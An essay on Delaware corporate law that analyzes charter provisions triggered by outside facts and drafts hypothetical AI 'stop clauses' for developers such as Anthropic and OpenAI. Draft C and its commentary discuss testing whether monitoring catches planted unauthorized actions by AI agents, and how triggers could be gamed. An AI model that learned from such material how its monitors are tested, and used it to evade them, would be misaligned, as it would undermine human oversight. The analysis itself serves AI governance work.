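> A merger requires 80% of the outstanding votes if the founder would have opposed it, and a majority otherwise.

If a charter requires an 80% vote for mergers its late founder would have opposed and specifies the vote for all others, the provision's effect is clear. But nobody can establish what the founder would have thought of a merger proposed ten years after their death. The drafter could fix this by requiring 80% if a named trustee states in writing that the founder would have opposed the merger. That statement would be a determination, and the company can establish whether the trustee made it.

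A provision can also depend on a fact that anyone can look up and still fail:

> Each preferred share earns a yearly dividend of $2, having regard to the consumer price index.

The government publishes the index. If it rises 4%, from 300 to 312, the holders will ask for $2.08. The company can answer that its board had regard to the index and decided to keep paying $2. The text does not settle the argument because it does not state how the index changes the dividend. A better version would multiply $2 by the latest December index and divide by the index for a stated earlier December, which gives $2.08.

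### A price that never becomes final

A 2014 merger case shows that a fact's effect can be clear and still leave people unable to find out how it applies to them. Optum, part of the UnitedHealth group, bought Audax. Holders of 66.9% of the voting stock approved the merger, but Cigna, a UnitedHealth competitor that owned about 23 million preferred shares, did not.

The merger agreement required Audax's former stockholders to compensate the buyer, potentially with everything they had received, if certain statements Audax had made about itself turned out to be false. Most of the statements expired after 18 months, but those on basic matters such as taxes and share capital never did. The buyer refused to pay Cigna its share of the price, just over $46 million, until Cigna accepted these terms.

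Parsons (2014), in *Cigna Health & Life Ins. Co. v. Audax Health Solutions, Inc.*, found that the repayment duty complied with the wording of section 251(b)'s outside-fact rule. A court's ruling that Audax had made a false statement would be a determination, and the agreement described the consequences of such a ruling at length. Cigna argued that an outside fact must be an objective figure used in a formula. Parsons rejected this, citing a 1993 decision involving Marriott that let a company's board determine the fair market value of its stock.

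The judge still refused to enforce the duty against Cigna. Section 251(b)(5) requires a merger agreement to state what the stockholders will receive, and Cigna could end up with anything from nothing to the full $46 million. Cigna could never be sure of the amount, because the buyer might bring a claim ten years later.

An escrow, in which a third party holds back some of the price, does not normally have this problem. If the escrow held $5 million of Cigna's $46 million for 18 months, Cigna would know that it would receive at least $41 million and by what date the amount would be final. Parsons did not decide whether a repayment duty with similar limits would be lawful.

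Each claim against Cigna would have produced a definite fact once a court ruled on it, so the problem was subtler than in the founder example. The problem also depended on section 251(b)(5), which has no equivalent for most charter provisions. A charter provision with the same flaw might therefore survive, unless someone needed a final answer by a particular time. For example, if the number of votes per share depended on a figure that an auditor could revise indefinitely, no election result would be final.

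The buyer also demanded that Cigna release almost all its legal claims against the buyer. The release appeared only in a form that stockholders had to sign to collect their money. The merger agreement mentioned the form and listed some of its contents, with the words "among other things". Parsons held the release unenforceable under contract law because Cigna would get nothing new in return. He also objected that wording as vague as "among other things" would let a buyer add almost any obligation after the merger. The words "subject to" in N-able's charter created much the same danger.

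### "Explicitly", "expressly" and "the precise way"

Section 102(d) requires the charter to state the effect "clearly and explicitly", while sections 151(a) and 251(b) use "clearly and expressly". A lawyer could argue that the legislature changed the word for a reason. In ordinary English, an express term is stated rather than implied. "Explicit" can also suggest that the statement is detailed and leaves no doubt, which would make section 102(d) slightly stricter.

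The argument that "explicitly" and "expressly" differ in meaning is weak, because "clearly" already excludes serious doubt in all three sections. Laster also treated the two phrases as interchangeable in the N-able case. He wrote that Bumble's charter had dealt "clearly and explicitly" with the effect of its outside facts, although Bumble's formula was a stock term under section 151(a), which uses "expressly". No court or treatise seems to have given the phrases different meanings. A drafter working under section 102(d) can therefore rely on the decisions about stock and mergers, which make up most of the case law.

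The Delaware State Bar Association committee used the phrase "precise way" in 1974 to explain the merger rule, and a treatise that Laster quoted in the Bumble case uses it to describe the 1983 change to section 151(a). The phrase is not in the statute. The committee's bill, attached to its commentary, required only that the agreement state the effect "clearly and expressly", so the committee evidently thought that the two phrases meant the same thing and that neither required stockholders to be able to calculate the result in advance.

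The fact's effect has to be precise, but the fact itself can be a matter of judgment. Suppose a charter lets holders exchange each preferred share for $100 worth of common stock, at a value the board determines. Nobody can predict how many common shares they will get, but the charter still states exactly how to apply the board's figure. If the board decides on $20 a share, each preferred share becomes five common shares.

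### How complicated the effect can be

Bumble's voting formula shows that a provision can be very complex and still meet the standard. The provision on Class B votes is a single sentence of more than 200 words. Laster called its language "stunningly complex" but upheld it. The sentence identifies each number the company needs and states what to do with it, so a patient person with the right records can work out the votes. One of those numbers, the exchange rate, came from a separate agreement, but the charter stated where it went in the calculation.

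N-able's reference to its stockholders agreement was much shorter and failed. The charter made the number of directors "subject to" rights under that agreement to elect more directors "under specified circumstances", but it did not specify any. Together, the two decisions suggest, as a working standard, that someone who has the charter and knows the outside facts should be able to reach the result without guessing at a missing step.

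The steps do not have to be arithmetic. In 2006 Aveta, a health insurer, bought Preferred Medicare Choice, which ran a network of doctors in Puerto Rico. More than 100 minority stockholders, many of them doctors in the network, neither signed the agreement nor voted on it. They were entitled to 39.07% of a total price that nobody knew at closing. Aveta paid $157 million in cash, and the rest depended on the company's working capital, medical claims it had not yet recorded, and its performance in 2006 and 2007. The agreement set out a procedure for each adjustment:

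1. Aveta calculated the amount from the company's books and sent the result to a representative of the stockholders.
2. The representative had 20 days to object.
3. If the two could not agree, the accounting firm Ernst & Young decided.

If the adjustments added $10 million to the total, the minority would receive $3.907 million of it.

About 110 former stockholders tried to revoke the representative's authority in 2007, and some of them sued in Puerto Rico. *Aveta Inc. v. Cavallieri* (Laster 2010) held that the procedure bound the minority whether or not the representative was their agent, because the agreement had "clearly and expressly" made the price depend on outside facts. Puerto Rico's merger statute governed this part of the case, but it followed the pre-1996 version of Delaware's section 251. That version did not yet define facts to include determinations, which makes the outcome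 even more helpful to drafters.

The Aveta agreement stated whose figure would count and what share of the total each group would get, although its drafters could not know what Ernst & Young would decide. When Parsons later compared this procedure with the repayment duty in Cigna's case, he noted that Aveta's adjustments depended on financial statements, did not put the whole price at risk and did not last forever.

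A very short provision can also be clear enough. In the Bumble case, Laster described *Sagusa v. Magellan Petroleum* (1993), in which the charter gave every stockholder one vote regardless of how many shares they owned. A holder of 1,000 shares therefore had a thousandth of a vote per share. The Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge to the provision, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

Long formulas carry a different risk, which is that they can be explicit and wrong. Under the Providence and Worcester railroad's voting scale, a holder of 1,050 shares had 100 votes. Laster rewrote this scale in terms of votes per share, to show that the choice of wording made no difference. His version gives each share a number of votes equal to the sum of two amounts:

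- 50 divided by the number of shares the owner holds;
- the number of shares above 50, divided by 20.

For 1,050 shares, the formula gives about 50 votes per share, or 52,550 in total. The second amount should also have been divided by the number of shares held. The error did not matter to the case, but the same text in a real charter would have given a large stockholder more than 500 times the intended votes. Testing the formula on a single holding would have revealed the error.

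### Ambiguity and outside evidence

A provision can be clear enough even if judges disagree about what it means. Avatex, a company in poor financial condition, planned to merge into a subsidiary it had just created. The merger would have turned its preferred stock into common stock and eliminated its charter. The charter protected preferred holders by requiring two-thirds of one preferred series to consent to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

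The Court of Chancery decided that the holders had no vote because it thought the harm to them would come from the conversion of their shares rather than from any change to the charter. Veasey (1998), in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court. In a consolidation, two companies combine into a new one and both old charters disappear. Veasey reasoned that the drafters would have had no reason to mention consolidations unless losing the whole charter counted as a repeal.

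Veasey, who had chaired the bar committee that wrote the phrase "precise way" in 1974, concluded that the charter "expressly and clearly stated" the holders' right to vote. He was applying the general rule that a charter must state the special rights of preferred stock, but that rule's wording is so close to the outside-fact standard that his approach should apply there too. A judge can read the whole charter and work out what a phrase must mean before deciding whether it is clear.

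Courts do not presume or imply special rights for preferred stock, so the charter has to state them clearly. Lawyers often call this strict construction, as Morris James does in its note *Court of Chancery Authorizes Use of Extrinsic Evidence to Construe Preferred Stock*, but Veasey disapproved of the term. He added that if the drafter leaves a provision hopelessly ambiguous, courts favor what a reasonable investor would expect.

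Evidence from outside the charter, such as early drafts and emails, raises a harder problem. Consider this provision:

> The board shall have seven directors, and an additional director for any fiscal year in which audited revenue exceeds $500 million.

After three such years in a row, the board would have eight directors if each extra seat lasts only a year, or ten if the seats accumulate. If another part of the charter limits the board to nine, that supports the first reading, and a court can rely on it just as Veasey relied on the word "consolidation". But the only clue might instead be an email in which the founders' lawyer explained that the seats should accumulate.

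Courts sometimes use evidence from outside a charter to interpret it. Morris James reports a Court of Chancery decision that allowed such evidence for ambiguous preferred-stock terms, and Strine was willing to rely on marketing materials in the Morgan Joseph case. But section 102(d) requires the charter itself to set out an outside fact's effect clearly. If a judge needs a private email to learn how many directors the company has, the charter has not done that, and someone reading the public filing could not find the answer.

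A court should probably interpret the charter from its own text first, and find the standard unmet if two reasonable meanings remain. Delaware courts do not seem to have settled this under section 102(d). A company could argue that the charter did state an effect and that ambiguity is an ordinary problem of interpretation. That argument is stronger for a private company whose few stockholders negotiated the wording together.

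According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Charter Interpretation Rules*, a 2011 decision involving KFC shows that courts are less inclined to use outside evidence to interpret a charter when the company's stock trades publicly. They rely more on fixed rules, such as a presumption that stockholders keep the right to make the decisions they usually make. Anyone who claims an unusual power under the charter is likely to lose unless the charter spells it out.

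### What happens when a provision fails

Section 102(d) does not state what happens to a provision that fails the standard. In the N-able case, Laster gave no effect to the defective reference to the stockholders agreement but upheld the part of the same sentence that let the two firms set the number of directors.

Removing a few words can change a provision a great deal. Without the reference, N-able's charter let the board fill vacancies as it chose, the opposite of what the firms had wanted.

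This solution works when the defective words are an exception to a complete rule. It works badly when the whole rule depends on them:

> The corporation shall redeem the preferred stock at $100 a share if its results justify it.

If a court deleted only the condition, the company would have to redeem the stock regardless of its results, which nobody agreed to. A court would more likely give the whole provision no effect. With a stop clause, the court would be choosing between a permanent halt and no halt.

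In Cigna's case the merger stood, and Parsons accepted that individual stockholders could agree by contract to the repayment duty. He refused only to impose it on those who had not consented. A court could not easily separate consenting from non-consenting stockholders under a charter because, as Laster explained in the Bumble case, the charter's terms must be the same for every share in a class. A defective charter provision would therefore normally fail for everyone, although some stockholders could still sign a separate contract.

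A court's decision to reject a whole provision can have a much larger effect than a decision to reject part of it. If a court had rejected only the tenfold multiplier in Bumble's formula, Whitney Wolfe Herd's single Class B share would still have carried about 25 million votes. If the court had rejected the whole formula, the default rule in section 212(a) would have left her share with one vote. A drafter can reduce this risk by adding a fallback, such as one vote per partnership unit if a court rejects the multiplier. A court might not always follow the fallback, but it would know what the drafter intended.

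## Writing and testing an AI stop clause

Anthropic and OpenAI both operate through Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' profits against a public benefit named in the charter. Neither company's charter appears to contain a stop clause, but both include provisions meant to promote safety, and Anthropic's already uses outside facts to determine who controls the company.

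### What the two companies' charters contain

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 to offer shares to the public, states the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a standing aim that no event starts or ends.

The terms of Anthropic's stock do depend on outside facts. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds a special class of stock called Class T, which elects a majority of the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how that power grew from one director to three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reader's account of an earlier charter, one of the dates depended on when the board "determines" that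 Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Section 102(d) allows this kind of provision, in which a determination triggers a consequence fixed in the charter, though the trigger here was money raised rather than what a model could do.

A duty to give notice is the closest thing in Anthropic's charter to a safety rule that depends on an outside fact. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous summary of the September 2026 charter, reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Someone must therefore assess the model's capability to determine whether the duty applies. However, the provision does not cover training or require a halt. It may also have changed, because loops expected another amendment just before the public offering. That offering has apparently closed, since *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) reports that Rao, the company's chief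 financial officer, sold 830,000 Class A shares on November 27.

The offering was also due to create a single Class F share for the founders' company, carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Its vote count depends on how many votes all the other shares have. If they have 1 billion, the Class F share needs about 1.004 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees were to get their own voting stock, which disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival.

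Under these terms, the trust's directors and the founders could together add a stop clause to Anthropic's charter and later remove it. The board has to propose a charter amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. The founders can then supply a majority of the general stockholder vote by themselves. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust.

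Delaware approved OpenAI Group PBC's 30-page charter on October 28, 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the charter's main safety provision requires directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, ranks this provision as the most important of 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The provision always applies, so it does not depend on an outside fact, and it does not require the company to stop anything.

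A safety committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can "require mitigation measures", which might include halting a release, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). The committee's decision is a determination, but the committee also chooses the measure, so it is directing the company rather than supplying a fact that triggers a rule already in the charter.

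OpenAI has made a promise that reads like a stop clause, but it is in the "OpenAI Charter", a statement on the company's website and not a corporate charter. OpenAI promised there to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. Delaware News (2025) lists a condition that the company use the principles in this document. Not For Private Gain's *Follow up* listed the "stop-and-assist" promise in 2025 among the safeguards whose status was unknown. A corporate charter that only pointed to the web page would probably fail for the same reason as N-able's reference to its stockholders agreement. Copying the promise into the corporate charter would fix that, but someone would still have to decide when a rival was close.

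### Draft A: "subject to" the safety policy

The three drafts that follow are illustrations for an imaginary developer.

> **Draft A (illustration).** The corporation shall halt the training of its AI models subject to its safety policy, as amended from time to time.

Draft A passes the first element of section 102(d), because a limit on what the company may do belongs under section 102(b)(1) and is not on the list of exclusions. It fails the second, because a safety policy is a set of provisions, and on Laster's reading a charter cannot import those. The company might argue that adopting the policy was an "action" and therefore a fact. Even if that were right and anyone could look the policy up, the fourth element would be missing, because the words "subject to" do not state what the policy does to training. The words "as amended from time to time" add another problem, since the board could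 rewrite the halt at any meeting.

Crossing out the defective words would leave a permanent ban on training that nobody intended, so the whole clause would probably fall.

Even if a court enforced Draft A, a clause tied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might not stop anything. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which the company's models improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic plans to respond to reaching that threshold by recording critical development work, looking for security threats from people and AI systems, testing its models' alignment, and publishing reports for outside review. These measures do not include a halt in training. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic declines to follow them unilaterally.

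### Draft B: "dangerous"

> **Draft B (illustration).** The corporation shall stop training its AI models if they become dangerous.

This draft also concerns an eligible subject, and a model's becoming dangerous is arguably an event. The first problem is the word "ascertainable", because no person or test settles whether a model is dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's models as they stood on July 15, 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A stockholder who wanted a halt could cite the possible crossing to argue that the models were dangerous, and the company could reply that METR had agreed the risk was low.

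The effect is unclear too. "Its AI models" could mean every model or only the dangerous ones, and nothing indicates when training may resume.

A stockholder could reasonably reply that Draft B doesn't need section 102(d). A charter can forbid the company to train dangerous models, and judges interpret broad words all the time. A court might well prefer to read the clause that way rather than strike it out. But the clause would then be valid but of little use, because a judge would have to decide whether a model was dangerous, and the company could keep training in the meantime unless the stockholder won an early injunction.

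### Draft C: a named evaluator and a fixed halt

> **Draft C (illustration).**
>
> 1. *Question.* By March 31 and September 30 each year, the corporation shall obtain the Evaluator's answer to this question: "Is it more likely than not that, over the past twelve months, the corporation's models improved at least twice as fast as they did on average from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance caused most of the increase?" The corporation shall give the Evaluator every record it requests for this purpose.
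> 2. *Form.* An answer counts only if it is a dated certificate, signed by the Evaluator's chief executive, that states "yes" or "no". It takes effect when the Evaluator delivers it to the corporation's secretary. The corporation shall publish it unaltered within two business days.
> 3. *Halt.* If the answer is "yes", from the third day after delivery neither the corporation nor any entity it controls shall train a Covered Model, whether by pretraining, reinforcement learning or any other method, or release or transfer one it has not already released. A Covered Model is one whose training, together with that of any model it was developed from, has used or would use more than 10^26 computing operations.
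> 4. *End.* The halt ends when the Evaluator certifies, in the same form, that the corporation's monitoring detected at least 95 of 100 unauthorized actions the Evaluator had planted in the work of the corporation's AI agents. A later answer of "no" does not end it.
> 5. *Evaluator.* The Evaluator is METR. If METR no longer exists or declines in writing to act, the Evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute and, failing that, an organization the American Arbitration Association selects. A body remains the Evaluator despite a change of name, department or legal form if it still tests advanced AI models.
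> 6. *Silence.* If no answer has taken effect by the thirtieth day after a due date, the halt in paragraph 3 applies from that day until an answer of "no" takes effect or, after an answer of "yes", until paragraph 4 ends it.

Like the other two drafts, Draft C passes the first element because it restricts the board, which the charter may do under section 141(a).

The certificate is a determination, and a missed deadline is an event, so both triggers are facts. The evaluator is asked how fast the models improved and why, which helps because asking whether the company should keep training would give the evaluator a management decision.

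The words "dated", "signature" and "delivers" make the fact ascertainable. A court only needs to determine whether the secretary received a certificate and which word was on it. The duty to publish gives outsiders the same information, but the halt does not depend on publication, so the company cannot delay it by withholding the certificate.

The fourth element depends entirely on paragraphs 3, 4 and 6, which state what must stop, for whom, and when the stop begins and ends. The evaluator has wide discretion in measuring improvement but none over the consequences. The phrase "any entity it controls" covers subsidiaries, which the charter in *Sunstates* did not. Counting the computing used for earlier models keeps a developer from dividing one large run into several small ones to avoid the clause.

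Paragraph 4 of the draft ties the end of the halt to the quality of the company's monitoring. If the halt instead ended once the models were no longer improving at twice the old rate, stopping training would itself slow progress and meet that condition, and the evaluator would have to let training resume with nothing made safer.

That paragraph is still flawed because it doesn't limit retests. Monitoring that really catches 90% of unauthorized actions would pass a single test of 100 about 6% of the time, but it would have about a 45% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Limiting tests to one per quarter would help.

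### Draft C in the autumn of 2026

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test case for Draft C. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its conclusions on November 5. Suppose Anthropic's charter had contained Draft C, and METR had delivered its certificate the day it published.

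The September 30 deadline would have passed without an answer. Under paragraph 6, the halt would have begun on October 30, the day after METR's team finished, and lasted at least until November 5. To avoid such a disruptive halt over a scheduling problem, a drafter should agree on a timetable with the evaluator before setting the due dates.

METR's answer is hard to predict. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taken alone, that estimate narrowly supports a "no". Overall, METR judged that the rate was likely around twice the old one, which could support either answer. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding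 Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which satisfies "caused most of the increase". A small change of wording would reverse the result. If the question were whether AI assistance *alone* had doubled the pace, the answer would be "no", because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a rate of 1.72 times the old one.

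Without paragraph 2, both sides would have claimed that METR's report supported them. The certificate requires the evaluator to choose, but an evaluator that felt unable to could stay silent, and the halt would then apply. Stockholders should know before they vote for the draft that it resolves doubt in favor of stopping.

Paragraph 2 also deals with redaction. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which would be enough under Draft C because the trigger is the conclusion, not the evidence. If the clause depended directly on the speed-up, stockholders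 would have to prove the speed-up from a report missing most of the strongest evidence. The certificate would reveal few trade secrets because it contains only a "yes" or "no", but the ban on altering it matters because a company with a general right of redaction could otherwise delete the trigger.

### "Observes", "expects" and "determines"

Anthropic's own policy applies its acceleration threshold if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, which the policy defines as two years of baseline progress in one. Zinner traced how the company's account of that threshold changed in its stock market filings:

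- On October 26 it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened to it in the past. The same filing warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On November 10 it disclosed that it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

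If the charter had required a halt on reaching this threshold, the result would have depended on the verb:

| Trigger | November 5 | November 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The corporation *observes* a doubling | No halt, unless a court finds that it had observed one | Same result, since Anthropic did not rely on current models |
| The corporation *expects* a doubling | Unclear | Halt |
| The corporation *determines* that it has met the threshold | No halt | Halt |
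| METR *determines* that the corporation has met the threshold | No halt without a clear finding | No halt, whatever Anthropic determines |

"Observes" is the slowest trigger. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company could be well past the danger point before it observed anything. "Expects" is the fastest, but it depends on what people inside the company think, and outsiders can't tell when they formed that expectation. On November 2, for example, Anthropic thought the threshold might be imminent, but it is unclear whether that counts as expecting it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish, so a stockholder would have little evidence of what the company expected.

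The word "determines" gives the clearest date. The November 10 statement is written, public and Anthropic's own, and the phrase "including the corporation" in section 102(d) plainly covers it. A drafter should still tie the date to the filing or a board resolution, because a company may reach a determination days before disclosing it. The larger problem is that a company facing an automatic halt would have an incentive to delay its determination, and might go on "evaluating" for a long time. Anthropic did not face an automatic halt when it made its determination.

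Anthropic's reports give some evidence of how much room a company has in deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. Its public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so the public answer was defensible. But when the figures are this close to the threshold, whoever makes the determination decides whether there is a halt.

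The best wording is probably a combination in which an outside evaluator determines whether to expect a doubling within, say, six months. That keeps the early warning but makes the clause depend on a signed document instead of the company's state of mind. The evaluator would need the company's forecasts, so the duty to hand over records becomes more important.

The clause also has to specify what must be causing the acceleration. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later it disclosed that the company had met it. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Draft C refers to "the corporation's models" over a year, so a finding about one model would not establish whether its condition had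 been met.

### When an institute changes its name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A charter written in 2024 could have named both bodies, under their old names, as successors to a private evaluator, and left out the last sentence of paragraph 5.

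The British case should cause little trouble, because the institute went on testing advanced models. The American change is more awkward, because the new name dropped "safety" and the government said the center would put more emphasis on standards and helping industry. A developer facing a "yes" from the renamed center could argue that its stockholders had chosen a safety institute, which no longer existed. That argument might fail, but resolving it could take months.

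Paragraph 5 would treat both bodies the same way, since each kept testing advanced AI models after its name changed. But the test is rather loose, because an institute that had given up research on dangerous abilities and now checked chatbots only for political bias would still qualify. The wording "if it still measures whether AI is speeding up AI research" would be stricter and would better match the question in paragraph 1. It would also disqualify more bodies, including some that had never done this work and would have to start.

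Under any version, if the evaluator changes, the company needs a new answer by the next due date. Unlike PennyMac's fallback, which carried forward the last dividend rate, Draft C is designed not to carry forward the old evaluator's last "no".

### Comparing possible triggers

An outside evaluator's finding is only one possible trigger. Here it is beside three others:

| Trigger | Can people ascertain it? | How could the company influence it? |
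|---|---|---|
| Regulator's order or finding | Easily, if it is public and dated | Lobbying, or moving work out of the regulator's reach |
| Outside auditor's finding | Easily, if the charter requires a signed certificate | Payment, access to records, redaction |
| Benchmark score | Easily, if an outsider runs a fixed test | Choice of test, settings and timing |
| Board's finding | From the minutes, which are normally private | Directly, since the board is part of the company |

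A regulator's decision is the hardest trigger for the company to control. But a binding order would stop the company even without a stop clause, so the clause is most useful when the regulator can only publish an opinion. The weakness of this trigger is that the regulator may never look at the model.

An outside auditor's reliability depends heavily on the terms of its work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. Anthropic has since announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That would make a trigger like Draft C's much more reliable.

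A board's finding depends on who sits on the board. In October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant, according to loops. The trust had elected three of the six serving directors. If those three had voted that a model was too dangerous to train and the other three had disagreed, the chief executive would have broken the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. OpenAI's directors are in a better legal position to make such a finding, because their charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests when making it.

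### Perplexity as a trigger

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a score that developers could use to pace themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him arguing for perplexity as a shared metric to inform safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For each fragment of a test text, take the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the loss, and

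perplexity = e^loss

if the logarithms are natural ones. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses equal perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would not cross an agreed limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. Paragraph 4 of Draft C sets a similar condition.

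A charter could easily use such a number. The effect of "the corporation shall stop pretraining any model whose loss falls below 0.76" is clear, but the loss is harder to ascertain. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check the score, and the company could change the code. The charter would have to require the test text to stay the same and have an outsider keep a copy and run the test.

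Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, listed in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good outputs. Second, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. Third, a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. He also noted that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable.

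His figures make the first objection vivid. Suppose a charter had required OpenAI to halt any model with a loss below 0.90:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The clause would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through two models that scored higher on the index.

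Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the same would hold, particularly once a cap gave developers a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

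Perplexity would work better as a prompt for review than as the trigger for the stop clause. A charter could require the evaluator to give a new answer within 60 days whenever a model's perplexity crossed a stated level. The evaluator could then consider factors that perplexity doesn't measure.

### A special class of stock

The same finding could instead shift power on the board. Anthropic's Class T is a partial model, since its right to elect directors grew when outside events occurred. A developer could issue a class of stock to an independent safety trust and tie that class's powers to Draft C's certificate:

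> **Special-stock design (illustration).** The holders of the Class S stock shall elect one of the corporation's seven directors. That director shall have one vote, except that the director shall have seven votes from the delivery of a certificate that states "yes" until the Evaluator delivers a certificate under paragraph 4.

Section 141(d) of the DGCL lets a charter give a class of stock its own directors and give those directors more votes than other directors. During the halt period, the Class S director would have seven of the board's thirteen votes. No director would lose a seat, and the company would not have to hold an election during a crisis. Section 102(d) supports the change in votes because the certificate is a determination and the charter states exactly what effect the certificate has.

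This design is more flexible than Draft C. The director could stop a kind of training that the drafters never thought of, or allow a small run needed to repair a fault. The director could also decide not to stop anything, and would owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders and hear from people who stood to lose money from a stop. Draft C leaves no such choice, which is its main attraction and also the main reason a company might refuse to adopt it.

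Special stock is also harder to repeal. The trust could use its class vote under section 242 to block any attempt to remove the seven votes. Nobody has that protection under Draft C alone. A charter could combine the two designs by requiring the Class S holder's consent to any amendment of Draft C. It should also require that consent before the company converts the Class S stock or removes its rights through a merger, given what happened to Greenmont's preferred shares. According to loops, Anthropic's September charter allowed conversion of Class T only if the trust agreed.

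A drafter might prefer to give the trust a majority of the stockholder votes after a "yes". At a company with Anthropic's structure, this would conflict with the founders' Class F share. If Class F always has 50.1% of all votes and the charter also gives Class S 51%, the total is 101.1%, which is impossible. Multiplying the trust's votes would not help, because the Class F share's votes would also rise and hold everyone else to 49.9%. The charter would have to suspend the Class F formula during the halt, and the founders would have to agree because the suspension would reduce their rights.
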